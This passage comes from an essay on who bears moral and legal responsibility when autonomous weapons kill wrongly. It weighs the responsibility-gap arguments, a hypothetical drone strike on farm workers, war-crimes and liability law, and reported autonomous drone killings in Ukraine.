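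The parties settled for having government experts write a draft, which is due by the end of 2028 and may not be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The delay matters in practice because armies will buy weapons and write their procedures for changing them before the experts finish.

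The experts are unlikely to agree on a firing threshold, and states couldn't verify one anyway. The experts could more easily agree that a state must repeat its weapons review whenever a change to settings, training or instructions might alter which people or objects a weapon attacks. This rule wouldn't require states to reveal their software, and a government could adopt it for its own forces before 2028.

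## Who answers for the resulting behaviour

However carefully a ministry reviews its drones, some will kill people who should have been spared. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be blamed. The idea dates from 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do. It would therefore be unfair to hold them responsible, so society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

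Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should answer when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. The argument against using such weapons has five steps:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly answer for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The designers can't, because they built the weapon to choose for itself and warned the army that it might choose badly.
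3. The commander can't, because the commander neither controls nor foresees the particular choice.
4. The weapon can't, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. There are no other candidates, so the army may not use the weapon.

*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes a passage in which Sparrow concedes that an army could insist on blaming the commander. But commanders would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

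People don't normally demand someone to answer for every wrongful death a weapon causes. A shell with a hidden defect can kill a family without anyone being at fault, and few people conclude that armies must give up artillery. Sparrow could reply that the shell malfunctioned, while the autonomous weapon worked as its makers intended. But if a drone is working as intended when it fires on trucks that may not be military targets, then somebody intended that behaviour and can be asked to answer for it.

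### What a deliberate setting changes

A commander who lowers a drone's firing threshold from 95 to 80 per cent puts people at greater risk of being mistaken for a target, and may be in a similar position to a drunk driver who kills someone. The driver doesn't know beforehand which pedestrian the car will hit, or whether it will hit anyone. Courts still convict drunk drivers who kill, because they made a death more likely without a good reason.

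Suppose the drone then attacks 20 vehicles that each score about 80 per cent, and the scores are accurate. About four of the attacks will be wrongful, and the chance that all 20 are correct is only about 1 per cent. The commander can't foresee which trucks will be full of farm workers but can foresee that some probably will be. Sparrow's claim about commanders is therefore true of each strike considered alone, but not of the 20 strikes taken together.

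Sparrow could still say that the commander answers only for taking a risk, which is a lesser wrong than killing someone. Two commanders may choose 80 for the same bad reason, and only one of their drones may encounter a farm truck. Most people would blame that drone's commander more, although both commanders took the same risk. This problem, which philosophers call moral luck, makes it hard to say how much blame a commander deserves. Careless driving raises the same problem, so autonomy didn't create it.

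A deliberate choice of setting matters less to responsibility if the setting doesn't do what its name suggests. Someone who adjusted Lockheed's aggressiveness factor could in good faith have expected different behaviour from what it produced. If the disposition came from training that nobody examined, nobody chose it deliberately. But somebody still decided to use the drone without finding out how it behaved, and they are at fault for not testing it if a reasonable test would have shown them.

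The remaining responsibility gap covers only harm that reasonable testing would have missed, such as harm caused by a drone's reaction to a rare arrangement of tarpaulin. This gap is much smaller than the one Sparrow described. A ministry can't escape blame by testing less, because it would then be responsible for the missing tests.

### Shared blame and prior limits

Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility separately and finds that none can bear all of it. The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith instead holds those who design a weapon and those who deploy it collectively responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can solve the problem of assigning responsibility within the chain of command, which already distributes it among many people.

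Dividing responsibility along the chain of command works well when each person's contribution is identifiable and large enough to matter. It works less well when forty people each made a small, understandable mistake, because perhaps none of them deserves prison. The chain of command also doesn't include the company's engineers.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone in a senior post agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the post. The agreement makes that person responsible, even if nothing else connects them to the deaths. An army that adopted this would always have someone who must explain a strike and perhaps resign over it. But agreeing to answer for a death doesn't make a person guilty of it, and it would be unjust to imprison someone for a killing they neither caused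 nor could have foreseen.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that commanders do have control. People can control a weapon through the limits they set before launch, including where and when it operates and what it may attack. One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a responsible commander keeps it away from building sites. On farmland, the commander might use it only at night, when the farmers are at home.

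In Wood's view, a commander who ignores the bulldozers still has control but is using it negligently. Wood compares this to firing a rifle blindly into the air, where the shooter controls the rifle but not where each bullet lands. Wood distinguishes such weapons, which extend the user's will, from systems onto which users offload their will.

This is the best answer to Sparrow for a drone with a tested threshold flying over a familiar road. It depends on the commander knowing the weapon's limits, and it excludes weapons that keep learning during use. Wood also assumes that everyone acts in good faith. If the company has retrained the software without telling the army, the drone no longer clearly extends the commander's will. Using an agent that decides for itself when the evidence is good enough looks more like offloading.

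"Responsibility" can mean several things, and establishing who is responsible in one sense may leave the others unresolved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, which the example of the drone over the road can illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care and the drone still hit a farm truck |
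| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their part to others | The commander can't say why the software mistook the truck for a launcher |
| Public accountability | An institution that explains itself to citizens | The ministry won't reveal the threshold or how it chose it |
| Active responsibility | People who understand their duty to prevent harm and can act on it | The engineer sees the penalty for mistakes as a tuning problem |

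Wood's limits and the idea of shared responsibility mainly address culpability. An officer who agrees to answer for the machine could help with public accountability, but may understand the software no better than anyone else. The last gap matters most when people choose a disposition, because at that point they can still prevent the deaths. Asking the engineer to write down whom a change endangers won't guarantee a good decision, but it makes the change harder to treat as only a technical matter.

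### Four people and one truck

In a hypothetical case, a drone kills four farm workers in a truck. Months earlier, an engineer at the manufacturer had reduced the training penalty for mistaken identifications because the previous version missed too many launchers. The ministry approved thresholds from 80 to 95 per cent, relying on tests of the previous version. The commander chose 80, the most aggressive setting allowed. An operator then launched the drone on market day.

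The drone's log shows that it scored the truck at 82. When investigators run the same recording through the previous version, the truck scores 74. The workers would have lived if the engineer had left the penalty alone, the commander had chosen 85, the ministry had set a higher minimum, or the operator had waited until evening.

Since all four decisions contributed, causation alone can't show who deserves blame. In criminal law, blame also depends on each person's state of mind. Broadly, people intend a death if they aim at it or know their actions will cause it. They are reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk, and negligent if they miss a risk that a reasonable person in their position would have noticed.

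| Person | Intent | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Trained the drone to attack farm trucks | Knew the new scores were too high and released the software anyway | Never checked whether the scores were still accurate |
| Ministry official | Approved 80 so that the drone would kill farmers | Knew that 80 was too low for this area and had no good reason to allow it | Didn't notice that the tests were of older software |
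| Commander | Wanted to kill people going to market | Knew the road would be busy and chose 80 without a military need | Never asked what 80 meant in practice |
| Operator | Recognised the farm workers and wanted them dead | Saw families on the road and launched regardless | Skipped a required check of the road |

Nothing in the story suggests intent. The official looks negligent, because the approval rested on tests of software that the drone no longer ran. Whether the engineer was at fault depends on what the company checked before release. Whether the commander was at fault depends on why they chose 80. If launchers on that road were about to fire on a town, the risk may have been justified, but if the commander only wanted more strikes to report, it was reckless.

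The operator may bear little blame despite being closest to the deaths, especially if nobody told them about the new software or the market. Blame can also grow over time. A commander who learns that the drone has already hit two farm trucks and leaves the setting at 80 can no longer claim ignorance of the risk.

### Why war-crimes law may miss a reckless setting

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have generally taken that phrase to require virtual certainty and have held that recklessness is not enough. A commander who believes that a truck is 80 per cent likely to be a launcher isn't virtually certain that the people in it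 are civilians.

A prosecutor might point to the whole series of strikes instead, but knowing that a long campaign will include mistakes doesn't distinguish a reckless commander from a careful one. Someone who orders 20 attacks at about 80 per cent can be 99 per cent sure that at least one will be wrongful, which is close to virtual certainty. A careful commander who ordered 100 attacks at 95 per cent could be just as sure. The difference is whether the risk was justified, which is a question about recklessness. Both commanders were also trying to hit launchers, so it is doubtful that either directed an attack against civilians.

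Additional Protocol I is broader. It requires states to punish people who "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack, and the ICRC's commentary takes that word to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

Supporters of the broader reading can argue that an attacker who doesn't care whether the target is a civilian may be as dangerous as one who wants to kill civilians. Defenders of the narrower reading point to the word "intentionally" in the Rome Statute, and to the principle that courts should not stretch a criminal law against the accused. They may also worry that fear of prosecution for taking risks would make commanders too timid, but that worry is overstated, because only an unjustified risk is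 reckless. The argument from the wording is strong at the ICC, however, so the same setting might lead to a conviction in one court and not in another.

This problem also arises when humans control the weapons. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Autonomy makes the problem worse because one person's unjustified choice can affect many attacks, even though nobody intended any of them to be wrongful.

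In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) expects that courts will seldom convict commanders whose weapons kill unforeseeably while nobody is watching. That seems right for deaths that nobody could have foreseen. But a low threshold for attacking makes it foreseeable that some wrongful deaths will occur, so when a commander is not convicted, the reason would often be that the law requires intent rather than that the commander was not at fault.

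### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for military commanders. They are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" resembles negligence, so the rule might seem to fit a commander who never asked what a threshold of 80 meant.

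But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, and an operator who made an honest mistake hasn't committed one either. The rule would apply if the operator deliberately launched the drone to kill families on the road and the commander should have known about the plan. It doesn't cover a commander whose only failing was a careless choice of setting.

One could extend the rule to treat the drone as a subordinate, making a commander guilty of failing to restrain it. This would close part of the gap, but it would stretch a rule meant for supervising people who are responsible for their own crimes. It might also make careless handling of equipment a war crime. A separate offence with a lower penalty would describe the wrong more accurately. National law can sometimes punish such carelessness already, as manslaughter or dereliction of duty, but only if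 a government is willing to prosecute its own officers.

### What states and companies owe

A state can be responsible even if none of its officials is guilty of a crime. International law treats what soldiers do in their official role as the state's own conduct, even when they exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I requires a state that breaks its rules to pay compensation where the case demands it. In the farm truck case, a court could hold the state responsible without deciding whether the official or the commander was more to blame. It could find that the state as a whole had failed to take feasible precautions, because it approved a range on outdated tests and then used the lowest threshold on market day.

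This is a good but incomplete answer to the problem of forty small mistakes. If everyone took proper precautions and the mistake was reasonable, the state may have broken no rule and may owe nothing. Even when the state did break a rule, victims rarely have a court where they can sue it, because states are generally immune from claims in other countries' courts. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians aboard the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, without accepting legal liability.

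Companies that supply the American military have their own legal defence. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash in 1983. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about.

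Suppose the company that made the drone were American and relied on this defence. A ministry that approves a range of thresholds has approved something precise, but a request only for a "balanced" drone is probably too vague. The defence might not cover the penalty for mistaken identifications if no official saw it. The duty to warn covers only dangers the manufacturer knows about, so a company that never checks its scores after retraining has nothing to disclose. A ministry can reduce the incentive not to check by requiring the checks in its contract.

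The farm workers' families might lose before a court considered those conditions. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that neither the military nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people whom American forces attacked in combat, even by mistake. A soldier injured by a badly designed weapon is therefore more likely to succeed in an American court than the family of a foreign civilian killed by one.

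### The killings in Ukraine

Two cases from Ukraine show how little outsiders may learn about the people behind a machine's behaviour. The earlier one took place near Bakhmut around mid-2024 but became public only on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist reported an account from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* summarises his account, in which ten quadcopters went to the front with a "Terminator mode" switched on. People later flew other drones over the area to see what had happened and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

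The evidence is thin. The deaths were inferred from that later flight, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, Kokhanovskyy claims first-hand knowledge but says his current company took no part.

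The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. If that is accurate, their firing threshold was close to zero, and the only caution was in the choice of area. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so the reported deaths may not have been wrongful. But such a drone would also attack a medic or a soldier trying to surrender. Whoever chose the area, whose name isn't public, had to be sure that no such people would be there.

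In the other case, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. They killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators believe the drones were fully autonomous, because they carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

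The investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The one from the petrol station wasn't encrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and, they said, the kinds of target its developers had trained it to recognise. They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it chose its own final target, such as a propane tank. The reporters photographed wreckage from two similar drones, but their article doesn't show wreckage from the one that killed the three people. The account therefore relies heavily on officials of a country at war with Russia, though the physical evidence fits it.

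Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians who were sheltering, and asks who intended those deaths, since the operators had selected a type of target and not a victim. But an attacker doesn't need a particular victim in mind to commit a war crime. If the petrol station was a civilian object, deliberately sending a drone to attack it was unlawful, whatever the drone hit there. If the station was supplying Ukrainian forces with fuel, it may have been a lawful target, and the question would be whether the attack was proportionate. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Before the drone took off, people had decided to test an experimental weapon over an inhabited city, and that decision looks reckless.

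The drone's developers chose what it would recognise, and its operators chose where to send it. The published accounts don't name these people or their unit, and they report no charges. Ukraine has been a member of the ICC since 2025, so the court could investigate crimes on Ukrainian territory, but Russia isn't a member and doesn't hand over suspects. The main obstacles to accountability are therefore finding and arresting the people who made the choices.

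Nvidia was less directly involved. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the company doesn't sell the computer in Russia, though buyers can get it through resale markets. Nvidia made a general-purpose computer and didn't train the drone to attack propane tanks, so a rule making companies liable for autonomous weapons should focus on those that develop the targeting software.

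### Blaming the wrong machine

Even people who were present may misjudge what went wrong, especially when several AI systems contributed. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), volunteers played the commander in a naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many of their five aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. The players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score only at the end.

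Players changed their approach more after a bad result than after a good one, but often in ways that had little to do with what had gone wrong. They tended to blame one of the two advisers and often failed to identify the decisions that had caused the loss. The study analysed only 26 people, all video game players aged 18 to 39, so it is weak evidence about officers. Still, officers may find it harder to work out what went wrong, because they might learn weeks later that a strike hit farm workers, and several programs may have found the truck, scored it and chosen the route.

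The army could punish the wrong person or adjust the wrong setting. If retraining inflated the scores, raising the threshold will only hide the fault for a while. Replacing the software may not help if the threshold was too low. Investigators can avoid some of these mistakes by replaying the recording and changing one thing at a time, as they did with the farm truck. They can do this only if the army kept the old software and a record of every setting.

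Parakh and Feigh also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to divide responsibility for good outcomes and tended to blame bad ones on a single person or machine. After a wrongful strike, the operator who launched the drone would be an obvious person to blame. An inquiry that stops there may leave the penalty the engineer set and the range the ministry set unchanged, so the next operator would launch a drone with the same settings.

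### Rules that do not depend on intent

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants binding obligations on states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. The case for such rules is strongest when a weapon flies without contact with its operators, because nobody may ever know what its sensors detected, and it may be impossible to prove what any one person intended. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the experts' draft before the Geneva conference for leaving this gap in accountability open and assigning no responsibility to companies.

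The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a related solution in 2016, which she called "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. Under her proposal, states would be responsible for serious violations of the law of war caused by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly.

A 1972 space treaty sets a precedent by requiring a state that launches an object into space to pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay Canada three million Canadian dollars. But satellites normally harm people by accident, whereas armies use weapons to kill, and the law permits some civilian deaths in attacks on lawful targets. Compensation without fault might therefore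 cover the family of a man killed because a drone misidentified him as a fighter, but not the relatives of civilians killed in a lawful strike on a nearby target.

Governments may object that such a rule would punish them for using machines that make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The simplest reply is to apply the same rule to soldiers' mistakes. Another objection is that a rich state could treat compensation as the price of killing people. After the Kunduz attack, the United States paid about $6,000 to the family of each person killed, a small fraction of the cost of a guided missile. A payment of that size would give a ministry little financial reason to raise a drone's threshold. Money alone also wouldn't meet Schwarz's demand that those who use force answer to the people subjected to it.

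Compensation rules, unlike criminal trials, can place the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. If states had to pay unless they could show who set the threshold, why they chose it and how they tested it, a state that deleted those records would lose its case. Manufacturers could similarly be liable for changes in the software's behaviour that they failed to test or disclose.

States could also make it an offence to approve or choose a setting without taking reasonable steps to learn what it does, much as they punish drunk driving even when nobody gets hurt. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended civilian deaths, or wait for any to occur. The official who approved a range of settings based on outdated tests could be charged before the drone reached the road.
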